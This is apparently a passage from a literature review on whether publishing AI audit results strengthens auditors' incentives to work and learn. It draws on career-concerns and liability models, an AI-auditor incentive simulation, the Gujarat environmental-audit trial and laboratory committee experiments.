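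On mundane tasks, publishing all results can reduce effort and make the results less informative about ability. In one of Rodina's examples, results best separate able people from weak ones when everyone makes a medium effort. If all results are public, someone from whom readers expect medium effort gains by making a high effort instead. But if readers expect high effort, results reveal too little about ability to make any effort worthwhile, so only low effort is stable. Reporting half of the successes as failures weakens the incentive to make a high effort, which makes medium effort stable.

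In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) use the standard career concerns model to find the rating system that gets the most effort from the person being rated. The best rating is a weighted sum of past results that combines information of different types and ages. In an earlier version, they describe one part of it as reflecting the rater's belief about the person and another as reflecting the person's own preferences, so it is not simply the best estimate of ability. A regulator who published scores for AI auditors would have to make them somewhat less accurate for clients to get more effort from auditors.

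### Which audits an auditor takes on

Auditors also differ in the work they choose, and some work rewards skill much more than other work. *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012) analyses this choice and is the paper closest to the question of whether publication makes auditors more expert. In the model, an agent who wants to look able chooses among projects, and others always see how the chosen project turns out. The agent's information about which project will turn out well depends on both ability and effort. Bar-Isaac compares how much effort the agent makes when others see which project the agent chose and when they don't.

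Making an agent's choice visible pushes the agent towards particular types of project. This strengthens the agent's reason to gather information if success in those projects depends heavily on it, and weakens that reason if they need little information. In an earlier summary of the work, Bar-Isaac (2009) wrote that visibility encourages information-gathering when the decisions it favours reveal more information to readers, and discourages it when they conceal information. Making the agent's information public can also have either effect, so publishing an auditor's raw evidence does not guarantee that the auditor will study harder.

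The success of a skill-sensitive AI audit, such as searching a new model for ways around its safeguards, depends heavily on the auditor's expertise. Expertise matters little in a checklist audit, such as confirming that a company has written the documents a rule requires. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Bar-Isaac.

| | Skill-sensitive audit | Checklist audit |
|---|---|---|
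| Able auditors are right | 90% | 80% |
| Weak auditors are right | 60% | 78% |
| Accuracy gained by learning | 5 points | 1 point |
| Reputation after a right verdict | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Reputation after a wrong verdict | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Worth of learning per checked verdict | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

Suppose an auditor does equal numbers of skill-sensitive audits and checklists, and readers see only whether each verdict was right. Because readers can't tell the two kinds apart, a right verdict takes the auditor's reputation to 0.55 and a wrong one takes it to 0.33. Learning is then worth about 0.007 per audit. If readers can also see which kind each audit was, they give full weight to the skill-sensitive verdicts, and learning is worth 0.010 for the same mix of audits. If this also leads the auditor to do only skill-sensitive audits, the figure rises to 0.02. If it leads the auditor to do only checklists,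 the figure falls to 0.0003, and the auditor has almost no reason to learn.

The effect of publication therefore depends mainly on which kind of work it makes attractive. An auditor that doesn't know its own ability has an expected reputation of 0.5 after either kind of audit, but it has a one in four chance of falling to 0.2 after the skill-sensitive one. Holmstrom similarly noticed that a manager who dislikes risk avoids investments that would accurately show their talent and prefers those that might fail for outside reasons.

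The choice between a checklist and a skill-sensitive audit can also depend on how an auditor's income rises with its reputation. If clients drop any auditor whose reputation falls below 0.4, a checklist is the safe option. If the best-paid work goes only to auditors above 0.55, an auditor can get that work only by choosing a skill-sensitive audit. An auditor that knows it has high ability has a further reason to choose the skill-sensitive audit, since it expects to end up with a reputation of 0.56. Readers may then take a preference for checklists as a sign of weakness, which would push weaker auditors towards skill-sensitive audits as well.

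Career stage matters too. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) compares simple advice, which is safe for an expert's reputation, with complex advice, which could turn out wrong. An older expert has less future employment to lose, so a client may prefer an older expert to a younger one who is probably more competent. Weakening an expert's incentives, for instance with tenure, can improve the advice for the same reason. A government institute with secure staff may be more willing than a small firm to attempt an audit that could embarrass it. But job security also gives staff less reason to become good at such audits, and the paper's model leaves this out because it holds the expert's competence fixed.

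When a team reaches a joint verdict, each member decides how much to prepare. *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, by Gersbach and Hahn, models members who can put in effort to become better informed and who differ in efficiency. Transparency makes them put in more effort, and correct decisions become more likely, though the members are generally worse off. The principal also gains later on, unless transparency leads the more and less efficient members to acquire information of the same quality.

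### Learning only what will show

Career concerns can even make people learn too much. In *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor (2001) consider a manager who decides how closely to examine a project before investing in it. Outsiders cannot see how much the manager spends on examining it. If they also see results only for the projects the manager accepts, the manager spends more than is efficient, because closer examination gives the manager some control over what outsiders will later find out.

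In that model, a manager's ability means being more likely to have a good project available, so the result does not carry over directly to auditors, whose ability lies in judging what they are given. But outcomes are unevenly visible in AI audits too, because incidents can expose a wrong pass while false alarms mostly stay hidden.

Suppose that half of all systems the invented auditors examine have a flaw, and that only passes are checked later. A pass still takes the auditor's reputation to 0.6 if the system proves sound and 0.2 if it proves flawed. A flaw report leaves it at 0.5, since skilled and unskilled auditors report flaws equally often. Catching a flaw rather than missing it therefore adds 0.3 to the auditor's reputation, while passing a sound system rather than raising a false alarm adds only 0.1. This makes learning to miss fewer flaws worth three times as much as learning to raise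 fewer false alarms. In total, learning is worth half of what it would be if every verdict were checked.

That may suit a regulator who fears missed flaws most. But an auditor whose tests find nothing now has an expected reputation of 0.5 whether it passes the system or reports a flaw, so even a slight dislike of risk would make it prefer the verdict that nobody will check.

### Staying silent to avoid judgement

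*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models experts whose predictions affect how much the public later learns about the outcome. This is often true of expert predictions, and it lets some experts control whether anyone can judge them. For example, if a reviewer's warning keeps people away from a product, few of them will find out whether it was any good. In the model, the public gets more precise information about a product when it expects the product to be better.

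Camara and Dupuis find that the expert reveals less when the public starts with a low opinion of the product, and that a better reputation can make an expert less credible. The second result may arise because more people obey a trusted expert's warning, so a wrong warning is less likely to be exposed. By the same logic, if a famous AI auditor wrongly advises against a release, its mistake may be less likely to be discovered than an unknown auditor's. Its warnings would then deserve less trust than its fame suggests, unless it published evidence that others could test.

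Everyone in a market can also end up staying silent. In one of Holmstrom's examples, the manager alone knows how promising a project is, and employers know only that the manager thought it worth proposing. They judge a failure as if the project had been as good as the average proposal. A manager whose project is only slightly promising is more likely to fail than employers assume, and so does not propose it. The average proposal then improves, employers judge failures more harshly, and managers with somewhat better projects stop proposing them too. In the only stable outcome nobody proposes anything, even though the managers do not mind risk. An auditor with an ambitious but unproven test faces a similar problem if clients cannot judge how hard the test was. Publishing the auditor's own estimate of the test's reliability beforehand would help, provided that other specialists could verify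 it.

*Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who sometimes holds a certificate in favour of a project and can release or withhold it. The client can go ahead only if the expert releases the certificate, and then decides how much effort to put in. The project succeeds only if it is sound and the client works hard enough. The public sees the result but not the client's effort.

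Making effort easier for clients can stop an expert from issuing certificates. Suppose the expert is one of the invented auditors, with a reputation of 0.5. A success raises it to 0.6 however hard the client worked. If the client makes 40% of full effort, a failure is easy to blame on the client and lowers the expert's reputation only to 0.46. If the client makes 90% of full effort, a failure lowers it to 0.29. When effort becomes easier, clients work harder, so failures do more damage to the expert's reputation. The expert may then withhold every certificate for good, even though each project would now be more valuable.

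Similarly, if an AI developer follows an auditor's advice carefully, a later failure points to the auditor. An expert withholds certificates in the model only under two assumptions. The first is that extra income matters less to an expert who already has plenty, so the expert dislikes risking a secure living. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that if the value of a reputation rises at a constant or increasing rate, the expert releases every certificate that a client would act on. The second assumption is that silence leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. If outsiders occasionally get an independent report on the expert's routine work, the expert's first choices can stay the same, but repeated reports eventually reveal the expert's ability. A programme of random back-checks would have that effect, because an auditor could not escape it by declining difficult work.

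Clients can also make honest mistakes less damaging to advisers. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), an adviser won't recommend a risky project unless confident enough, because only recommended projects can put a failure on the adviser's record. The cheapest way to get more recommendations is to pay the adviser after a failure. Suppose the client wants recommendations from anyone at least 60% confident, an adviser at that threshold needs an extra incentive of 1, and the average recommendation has an 80% chance of success. Paying 2.5 after a failure provides that incentive and costs an average of 0.5 per recommendation, because only a fifth of projects fail. A success bonus would have to be 1.67 and would cost 1.33 per recommendation, since most of it would go to confident advisers who needed no encouragement. A promise to keep the adviser on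 after a reasonable mistake can also work in place of cash.

Cushioning failure in this way also weakens the incentive to learn, because it narrows the difference in reward between being right and being wrong. The model omits this drawback because it assumes that the adviser's accuracy depends only on ability and cannot improve. If a client made up half of the loss from a wrong verdict, the invented auditor would stand to lose 0.15 of reputation instead of 0.3, and training would be worth 0.0125 instead of 0.02. A client who wants auditors both to attempt hard audits and to study for them would do better to protect those whose methods were sound, since that would also reward good methods.

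### How well the assumptions fit AI auditors

All of these models rely on uncertainty about ability, which fits AI auditing well. The field is young, few verdicts are ever checked, and the systems being tested change quickly.

The assumption that the auditor chooses the project fits commercial AI audits less well, because the audited company has a say in the scope set by the contract. If the results will be public, the company has its own reason to prefer a checklist, since it would rather not pay for a search that might embarrass it. Publication could therefore push audits towards checklists even if every auditor would rather do something harder. Independent researchers who choose their own targets are closer to Bar-Isaac's agent, as are government institutes if companies give them access.

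An auditor's income also doesn't always depend on a reputation for accuracy. METR is funded by donors, and the British institute by public money. Donors and ministers may reward prominence, which an auditor can gain from one striking finding long before anyone checks it. In the models, this is equivalent to a low chance of a later check, which gives auditors little reason to learn.

Learning is also easier to see than the effort in Holmstrom's model. Readers notice when an auditor hires a well-known specialist or publishes a new method. In Dewatripont and colleagues' model, work can raise a person's future ability, and the market can then reward that work even if it observes it directly. Publishing methods may therefore reward auditors for learning before an incident occurs, but only to the extent that specialists read the methods, since few others can judge them.

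Finally, clients may care less about an auditor's skill than about whether it shares their goals. In *Constraining to Motivate* (2021), an agent wants to convince a principal that they share the same goals, so that the principal will keep the agent on. Agents who share the goals and agents who don't both make the choice that secures their position, without first finding out whether it is right. At some prices of information, an agent who did not care about staying on would have bought the information and used it. Similarly, if an AI auditor needs a developer to let it back in, and only one verdict will secure that, the auditor gains little from knowing whether the verdict is true.

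## Models of liability, binding standards and clients who cannot judge an audit

Auditors can have reasons other than reputation to do good work. If a wrong verdict leads to a claim for damages, being careful saves the auditor money even when nobody follows its record. A regulator can require a minimum amount of testing, and a government can pay for audits that clients would not buy. Publication still matters because it changes how much people rely on an audit, and therefore how much a mistake costs.

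### Damages after a wrong pass

Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2014), in *Does Audit Transparency Improve Audit Quality and Investment Efficiency?*, model an auditor who must compensate investors after certain mistakes. They ask whether the auditor works harder when investors learn how precise the audit was. At the time, the American audit regulator was considering making auditors say more than "pass" or "fail". The journal version is *The Effects of Audit Quality Disclosure on Audit Effort and Investment Efficiency* (2019). Events in the 2014 model run in this order:

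1. Chance settles whether a company's project is good or bad. The company's accounting system gives a reading that matches the truth with probability q.
2. The manager wants the investment and always reports a good reading, whatever the real one was.
3. The auditor chooses how hard to work, which nobody else sees. Harder work makes a precise audit more likely. The auditor then passes the report or objects to it.
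4. Investors see the verdict, get a private hint of their own and decide whether to invest.
5. If investors back a bad project after a pass, and the accounting system had correctly given a bad reading, the auditor repays them a fixed share of the investment.

An auditor who objects has to explain why, so investors can always judge the precision of an objection. Chen and colleagues compare a rule under which investors also learn the precision of a pass with one under which they don't.

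The auditor pays only if it wrongly passes a report and investors then act on the pass. Hard work makes a wrong pass less likely. But if investors can see that the audit was precise, hard work may also make them more willing to act on a pass, which exposes the auditor to more claims.

In one of the paper's examples, damages are half the investment, and the auditor's evidence is right 70% of the time in a precise audit and 50% in an imprecise one. Suppose also that the accounting system is right 90% of the time and that investors expect one audit in five to be precise. For a bad project, the paper's formulas then give:

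| | Precise audit | Imprecise audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor wrongly passes the report | 27% | 45% |
| Investors act on a pass if they see its precision | 58% | 42% |
| Auditor pays damages | 16% | 19% |
| Investors act on a pass if they don't see its precision | 45% | 45% |
| Auditor pays damages | 12% | 20% |

A more precise audit lowers the auditor's chance of paying a claim by 3 percentage points if investors can see how precise it is, and by 8 if they can't. Disclosure therefore removes most of the auditor's reason to make the audit precise, because cautious investors stay away after an imprecise one, which protects the auditor from claims.

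The result reverses when the company's own accounts are poor. If the accounting system is right only 52% of the time, investors learn little about the project from a pass and value it mainly as insurance. They are more willing to invest after an imprecise audit because it is more likely to have missed a false report, which would entitle them to compensation. An auditor that does imprecise work therefore faces more claims if investors can see its precision. Greater precision lowers the auditor's chance of paying compensation by 3.9 percentage points with disclosure and 3.4 without it.

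Disclosure raises effort when q, the probability that the accounts are right, is below the value that solves 2q − 1 = αq², and lowers effort when q is above it. Here α is the share of the investment that the auditor must repay. The threshold is 59% if α is 0.5 and 69% if α is 0.8.

Higher damages don't always restore the lost effort, and they encourage investors to back doubtful projects for the compensation. In a simplified version of the model, a regulator sets damages to produce the best investments. Once the accounts are reliable enough, the best choice under disclosure is no damages, even though the auditor then makes little effort.

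In an AI audit, the developer's safety documentation corresponds to the accounts in a financial audit. If that documentation is fairly reliable, an auditor who passes a system but publishes low confidence in that result may escape the consequences of having done little work. This seems to conflict with Holmstrom's model, in which publishing an auditor's time and access strengthens its motive to work. But the company usually decides how many days an auditor gets, whereas precision in Chen and colleagues' model depends on the auditor's effort. Publishing the conditions the company imposed is therefore safer than relying on the auditor's stated confidence.

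Chen and colleagues also assume that precision benefits the auditor only by lowering damages, since nobody in the model hires the auditor again. The model is a poor guide to AI auditors that nobody can sue or that are too small to pay damages.

### A minimum amount of testing

Regulators often set minimum standards because careless auditors don't always have to pay damages. Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, show that such a standard can lead auditors to acquire less expertise. In their model, an auditor first pays for expertise, meaning the ability to judge how risky a particular audit is. A client sees how expert the auditor is and bargains over the fee. The auditor then learns whether it would have to pay damages for wrongly passing a project, assesses the risk and chooses how much to test, subject to the minimum standard. The client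 invests in the project if the auditor passes it.

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose an AI system has a one in ten chance of a flaw that would cost $10 million. Low-risk and high-risk systems are equally common, and without testing, an auditor would miss the flaw 20% of the time in a low-risk system and 80% of the time in a high-risk one. Each day of testing removes a tenth of the starting chance of a miss. Two days of testing cost $20,000, five cost $125,000 and eight cost $320,000.

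An expert auditor can tell low-risk systems from high-risk ones, and does best to test a low-risk system for two days and a high-risk one for eight. A non-expert can't, and does best to test every system for five days. After costs, the expert's audits are worth $170,000 on average and the non-expert's $125,000, so expertise is worth $45,000 per audit.

If auditors must test every system for at least five days, the expert wastes three days on each low-risk system, and the value of expertise falls to $22,500. If the minimum is eight days, both auditors test every system for eight days, so expertise is worth nothing.

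The auditor keeps only part of this value. Suppose only half of auditors would ever have to pay damages, and bargaining gives the auditor half of what an audit is worth. An auditor who will never pay damages does the minimum and gains nothing from judgement. Expertise therefore earns an auditor, on average, a quarter of its value, which is $8,750 per audit with a four-day minimum and $5,625 with a five-day one. If acquiring expertise costs $7,000 per audit, auditors acquire it under the four-day rule but not under the five-day rule.

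With a four-day minimum, auditors miss 22% of flaws. When the regulator raises the minimum to five days, the miss rate first falls to 19%, because experts still have their skill and careless auditors test more. Once auditors stop acquiring expertise, the rate rises to 25%. Gao and Zhang prove in general that a tighter standard always raises audit quality while expertise is fixed, but may lower quality once auditors can adjust their expertise. A regulator who looks only at early results will therefore tend to set the minimum too high.

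The best minimum standard is lower for more complex audits, where judgement matters more. A regulator might therefore prescribe in detail how to check a company's documents but leave auditors free to decide how to search a new model for dangerous abilities. Gao and Zhang cite a 2004 rule on testing companies' financial controls. The American regulator later loosened it, conceding that such requirements could encourage a "checklist approach to compliance".

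Under the evaluators' voluntary standard, the audited company gives auditors a minimum number of working days with a model. The standard binds the company and doesn't tell auditors how to spend that time, so it shouldn't make their judgement less valuable.

Gao and Zhang don't study publication, but their equations imply that making an auditor's expertise visible would weaken the motive to acquire it. A client who sees that an auditor is skilled knows that the audit will cost the auditor less in wasted testing and damages, and bargains for a lower fee. If the client couldn't see the expertise, and the fee depended on what the client expected, the auditor would keep the whole saving. In the example, learning would then earn $11,250 per audit under the five-day rule, which is more than it costs. This conclusion depends on leaving out the extra business that visible skill can bring.

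The result also depends on how expertise is defined. An auditor who learns to run the same tests more cheaply may gain as much under a strict minimum standard as under a loose one. Gao and Zhang add that training rules could require expertise directly, though no rule could guarantee all of it.

### Naming the people who did the audit

Publishing the names of individual auditors lets other employers see whom to hire. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye model how an audit firm responds. The firm has two partners, one with a better reputation than the other, and two clients, one complex and one simple. Ability matters more on the complex audit. In each of two periods, the firm assigns the partners, they do the audits, and the results become known.

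If the firm doesn't publish partners' names, outsiders can't tell which partner did well, so the firm can keep both partners at average pay. It gives the complex client to the better partner. If it has to publish names, a partner who succeeds on the complex audit may get an outside offer, which the firm must match to keep them. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the better partner the simple client in the first period.

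Suppose able partners catch 90% of flaws at a complex client and 95% at a simple one, while weak partners catch 50% and 85%. The partner at the complex client has an 80% chance of being able, and the partner at the simple one has a 40% chance. Swapping them raises the chance of missing a flaw at the complex client from 18% to 34% and lowers it at the simple one from 11% to 7%. Suppose also that a partner who catches a flaw at the complex client has a one in five chance of an outside offer, which would raise the pay of someone known to be able by $1 million and of others in proportion to their reputation. When both clients' projects are flawed, the swap saves the firm an expected $72,000 in pay. The firm gains from the swap if each missed flaw costs it less than $600,000, provided that the complex client still thinks the audit worth buying.

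Naming can therefore lower audit quality when firms face small penalties and rivals compete hard for staff. When partners bid for clients themselves, the better partner still gets the complex client, but has to cut the first-period fee to win it. Clients pay more over both periods than they would without naming. Deng and colleagues suggest that such responses may explain why studies of naming disagree.

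AI audits may be prone to this problem, since developers and other auditors can all use the same skills. An organisation that publishes who led each evaluation might put its best people on work that wins them less attention. However, Deng and colleagues assume that ability is fixed and that partners never shirk. Their model therefore leaves out the main argument for naming, that people work and study harder when their names are on the result. It also leaves out learning on the job. If partners learn more from difficult audits, as seems likely, a firm that keeps its better partner away from them also slows that partner's progress.

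### When a government cannot tell good auditors from bad

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents the only one of these models that is about AI auditors. In it, a government requires AI companies to use private auditors and wants some auditors to invest in better methods. Each auditor first chooses whether to be good or poor. On income from clients alone, a good auditor loses 1 unit and a poor one breaks even. Companies see the auditor's quality and then decide whether to develop AI safely. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The government can't see an auditor's quality, so it must base any payment on something else.

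Bova et al. concentrate on cases where companies would cut corners if left alone but behave safely when they face a good auditor. A good auditor then has nothing to catch. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn:

| How the government pays | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| The same subsidy to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
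| A subsidy it takes back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat subsidy leaves the gap between good and poor auditors unchanged. A bounty for catching unsafe companies pays good auditors nothing when their auditing leads companies to behave safely. Bova et al. recommend a subsidy that the government can take back, which they call a "vigilant incentive". Good auditing is then profitable as long as the subsidy exceeds the extra cost of auditing well. The required subsidy rises somewhat if poor auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies too.

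To test whether auditors would learn to respond to these incentives, Bova et al. simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy more successful rivals and occasionally try something new. With bounties, auditors end up doing poor audits and companies behave unsafely. With vigilant incentives, many auditors become good, but not all. If companies drift into behaving safely whoever audits them, poor-quality auditors keep their subsidy too, so auditors stop investing in quality and unsafe behaviour returns. The incentive also works less well with only 10 AI companies, a number closer to the real market for the most powerful models.

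Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can act as a bounty if catching unsafe companies earns auditors trust and then business. A published tally of flaws would have this effect. Auditors would gain most from careless companies and little from those they had persuaded to behave safely, and some might exaggerate what they found. Even a modest bounty can undermine a vigilant scheme, which in the simulations survives when bounties make up 10% of the payment but collapses at 20%.

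The recommended scheme depends heavily on later checks, because the government can take a subsidy back only if it discovers what the auditor missed. Bova et al. assume that it always does. If it discovers only some misses, a poor auditor often keeps the money, and the subsidy must exceed the extra cost of good auditing divided by the chance of discovery. The subsidy would have to be more than 3.3 times that extra cost if the government discovers 30% of misses, and more than 10 times if it discovers 10%. To find misses reliably, the government would need much of the skill it is trying to encourage in auditors.

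Published methods could reduce the need for the scheme. If government specialists could recognise good auditing from the methods, the government could pay good auditors directly. The model rules this out, even though it lets AI companies recognise a good auditor before the audit starts.

### Evaluators that charge the companies they rate

In the models described so far, the audited company cannot buy a better result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which it can. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. The market also includes an evaluator that publishes the developers' scores, a regulator, investors and a news outlet. Language models decide what the developers, the regulator and the investors do in some runs, and fixed rules decide in the others.

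In one experiment, the evaluator charges developers for each model they submit, publishes only their best score and sells early access to new tests. Testing many versions raises the best score through luck alone. Dave and colleagues compared two pairs of runs in which language models made the decisions. The gap between published scores and what customers got widened in both, by 0.011 and 0.008, with scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Two pairs are too few to show that selling attempts makes scores less reliable. Other outcomes depended more on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions than on the evaluator's business model. An index of market concentration fell by 0.029 on average in the two pairs but rose by 0.041 across 30 comparisons under fixed rules, and the rise could easily have been chance.

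Their larger experiment compares published tests with tests whose questions the evaluator withholds, using 10 language-model runs and 50 fixed-rule runs for each arrangement. In the language-model runs, withholding the questions narrowed the gap between scores and customers' experience on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on three. Every withheld test moved some credit away from the skill it was meant to measure, and the gap widened where that credit went to skills in which developers were already stronger. In the simulation, a withheld test of medical reasoning gave too much credit for general reasoning, which developers had already built up, and too little for medical knowledge.

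Dave and colleagues chose the skills that each hidden test rewards, so their experiment can show how a private test misleads but not how often real private tests do. Customers in the simulation never learn to distrust an evaluator that sells extra attempts, so it can't show whether publishing an evaluator's past mistakes would restrain the evaluator.

### Which publication rule follows from each model

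| Source | Publication rule that follows | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Publish the precision of a pass only if the company's own reports are poor | The auditor's only stake is damages to people who act on a pass |
| Gao and Zhang | Don't show clients the auditor's skill before they agree a fee | Skill saves the auditor money, and a client who sees it bargains the fee down |
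| Deng and colleagues | Name the firm but not the individual if a missed flaw costs the firm little | Success on a hard audit brings outside offers, and ability is fixed |
| Bova et al. | Publish what auditors missed, and don't rank them by flaws found | Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor |
| Dave and colleagues | Withhold test questions unless they give undue credit for skills that developers have already built up | Hidden questions reward skills that the researchers set in advance |

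The case for secrecy in the first three rows depends on someone other than the auditor gaining from what publication reveals. Investors avoid a weak audit before it can cost the auditor anything, clients negotiate a lower fee, or a rival hires the partner. In models of career concerns, the same information brings the auditor more work. A commercial firm that bargains with a few large developers may be closer to Gao and Zhang's auditor, while a non-profit that depends on grants and its public standing is closer to Holmstrom's manager.

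Publishing missed flaws is the rule with the widest support. In Gao and Zhang's model, auditors acquire more expertise when they are more likely to have to pay damages, and in Deng and colleagues' model, firms assign their partners better when a missed flaw costs more.

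## Experiments with auditors and other experts

The models differ on publication partly because they rest on different assumptions about how auditors and their readers behave. Experiments have tested some of these assumptions on working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and on students in laboratories.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees, and the regulator could bar anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one honestly at a textile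 plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 as they were. The new system had four parts:

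- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

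Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of plants under that system met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks showed levels above it. Auditors often wrote down a figure slightly under the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
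| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings of all pollutants that auditors put within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

So the new system removed about 80% of the false passes, though some invention clearly continued.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mostly because of cleaner water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old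 system, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

### Did the auditors become more skilled?

Publishing AI audit results probably doesn't make auditors more expert, though the pollution-audit trial wasn't designed to test this. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. If they had become more skilled, they would have been more accurate at both groups of plants. Instead, they were more honest and more willing to do the work under the new system.

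The trial's closest evidence on learning is that auditors who had been skipping samples started to take them, which cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit. But they were gathering evidence about one plant by a standard procedure, which is closer to a checklist audit than a skill-sensitive one and didn't require them to spend a year learning a new skill.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a bundle and say that their sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy bonuses began. This hints that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but all the auditors in the scheme started getting them at the same time, so some other event that year could explain the jump. At plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a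 client back-checked reported more accurately, which suggests that expecting a check matters in itself.

The bonus alone can't explain why auditors reported more truthfully. An auditor who invented every reading and landed in the bottom pay group would have earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the top half, but would have saved 26,000 rupees by not doing the work. Auditors also reported more truthfully in the first year, before any bonus existed. They presumably feared that the regulator would strike them off, or that they would get no more work from the scheme.

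The results fit Bova et al.'s prediction that auditors do better work when their pay depends on what they miss rather than on how many violations they catch. Auditors in Gujarat gained nothing by exaggerating, because their bonus depended on matching the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty. But their misses were found only because the researchers paid for the back-checks.

### Accuracy that the market never saw

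The Gujarat trial is often a good argument for checking auditors, but a much weaker one for publishing the results, because nobody published them. The regulator received only a summary of auditors' accuracy, which wasn't detailed enough to punish a particular auditor, and no plant could use it to choose one. The later checks improved verdicts without giving auditors a public reputation.

Publishing accuracy scores might even have done harm under the old system. Plants wanted favourable reports, and a reputation for leniency brought an auditor business. A public ranking would have shown plants which auditors were accurate, and so which to avoid. The trial prevented this by not letting plants choose their auditors.

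Even under the old system, some auditors did good work. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that these auditors survived by using their good name to protect selected clients from the regulator. Plants with high-quality auditors received fewer costly penalties, and those auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise. If so, an auditor can build a reputation for accuracy with some reports and use it to protect clients in others. Reputation then rewards some skill, but a good name doesn't guarantee that any single verdict is accurate.

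### Committees under observation

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) varied how much outsiders could see, which nobody did in Gujarat. Their experiment used 132 students in Zurich. (The figures here come from the 2016 draft; the journal version appeared in 2018.) In each of 20 rounds, two students formed a committee and a third observed them. A computer chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability, and the committee had to say which. A quarter of committee members had high ability, meaning they always saw a ball of the jar's colour. The rest saw a ball that matched the jar only 55% of the time. Members knew their own ability. They told each other what they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted, and the committee chose red only if both voted red.

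The observer then learned the true colour and estimated the chance that each member was able. Members were paid according to that estimate, so they gained from being right only if it made them look able. In audit terms, a red jar stands for a flawed system and a blue jar for a sound one, so the committee declares a flaw only if its members are unanimous.

| What the observer saw | Flaws missed | False alarms | All errors |
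|---|---|---|---|
| The joint decision only | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 46% | 16% | 31% |
| The votes and the whole discussion | 51% | 16% | 33% |

The differences in total errors could be due to chance, but the rise in missed flaws and the fall in false alarms are too large to be. Under full observation, about half of the members who claimed to be able were lying. When a partner who claimed to be able reported the opposite colour, every weak member changed their mind under secrecy, but fewer than half did under full observation, because changing their mind was a sign of weakness.

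Students who were being observed stuck to their own poor evidence when they should have deferred to someone better informed. An auditor who has published a preliminary finding may be similarly reluctant to revise it. This danger differs from the conformism in Prat's model.

Levy's model predicts that secrecy favours whichever outcome the voting rule makes the default, but Fehrler and Hughes found in an experiment with students that publicity favoured it. The most likely reason is that Levy's committee members can't talk to each other, while the students could pool their evidence before voting and did so honestly in the secret condition. Audit teams also talk, so the experiment is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the model.

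The default matters a lot here. With these error rates, full observation is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least twice as much harm as a missed flaw, and few regulators of powerful AI systems would accept that weighting. If a system instead passed only by unanimous vote, the same behaviour should produce fewer undeserved passes but also hold back more sound systems.

One compromise is to publish each member's vote and keep the discussion private. In theory this should have done as well as secrecy, but it did almost as badly as full observation. This time the cause was the able members, 19% of whom lied in the private discussion about the colour they had seen, apparently to stop weaker partners from copying them and looking equally able. Publishing individual verdicts may therefore discourage an audit team's best members from helping the others.

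### Effort when ability is already known

Holmstrom's model predicts that people work harder when employers are unsure of their talent. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) tested this in *Career concerns incentives* with 84 students in Bonn and London. Students played in groups of seven for 12 rounds, three as managers and four as firms. Each manager had a random ability from 0 to 19, which the manager couldn't see, and chose a costly effort from 0 to 19. The firms then bid for the managers. Only ability was worth money to a firm, so managers could use effort only to look more able.

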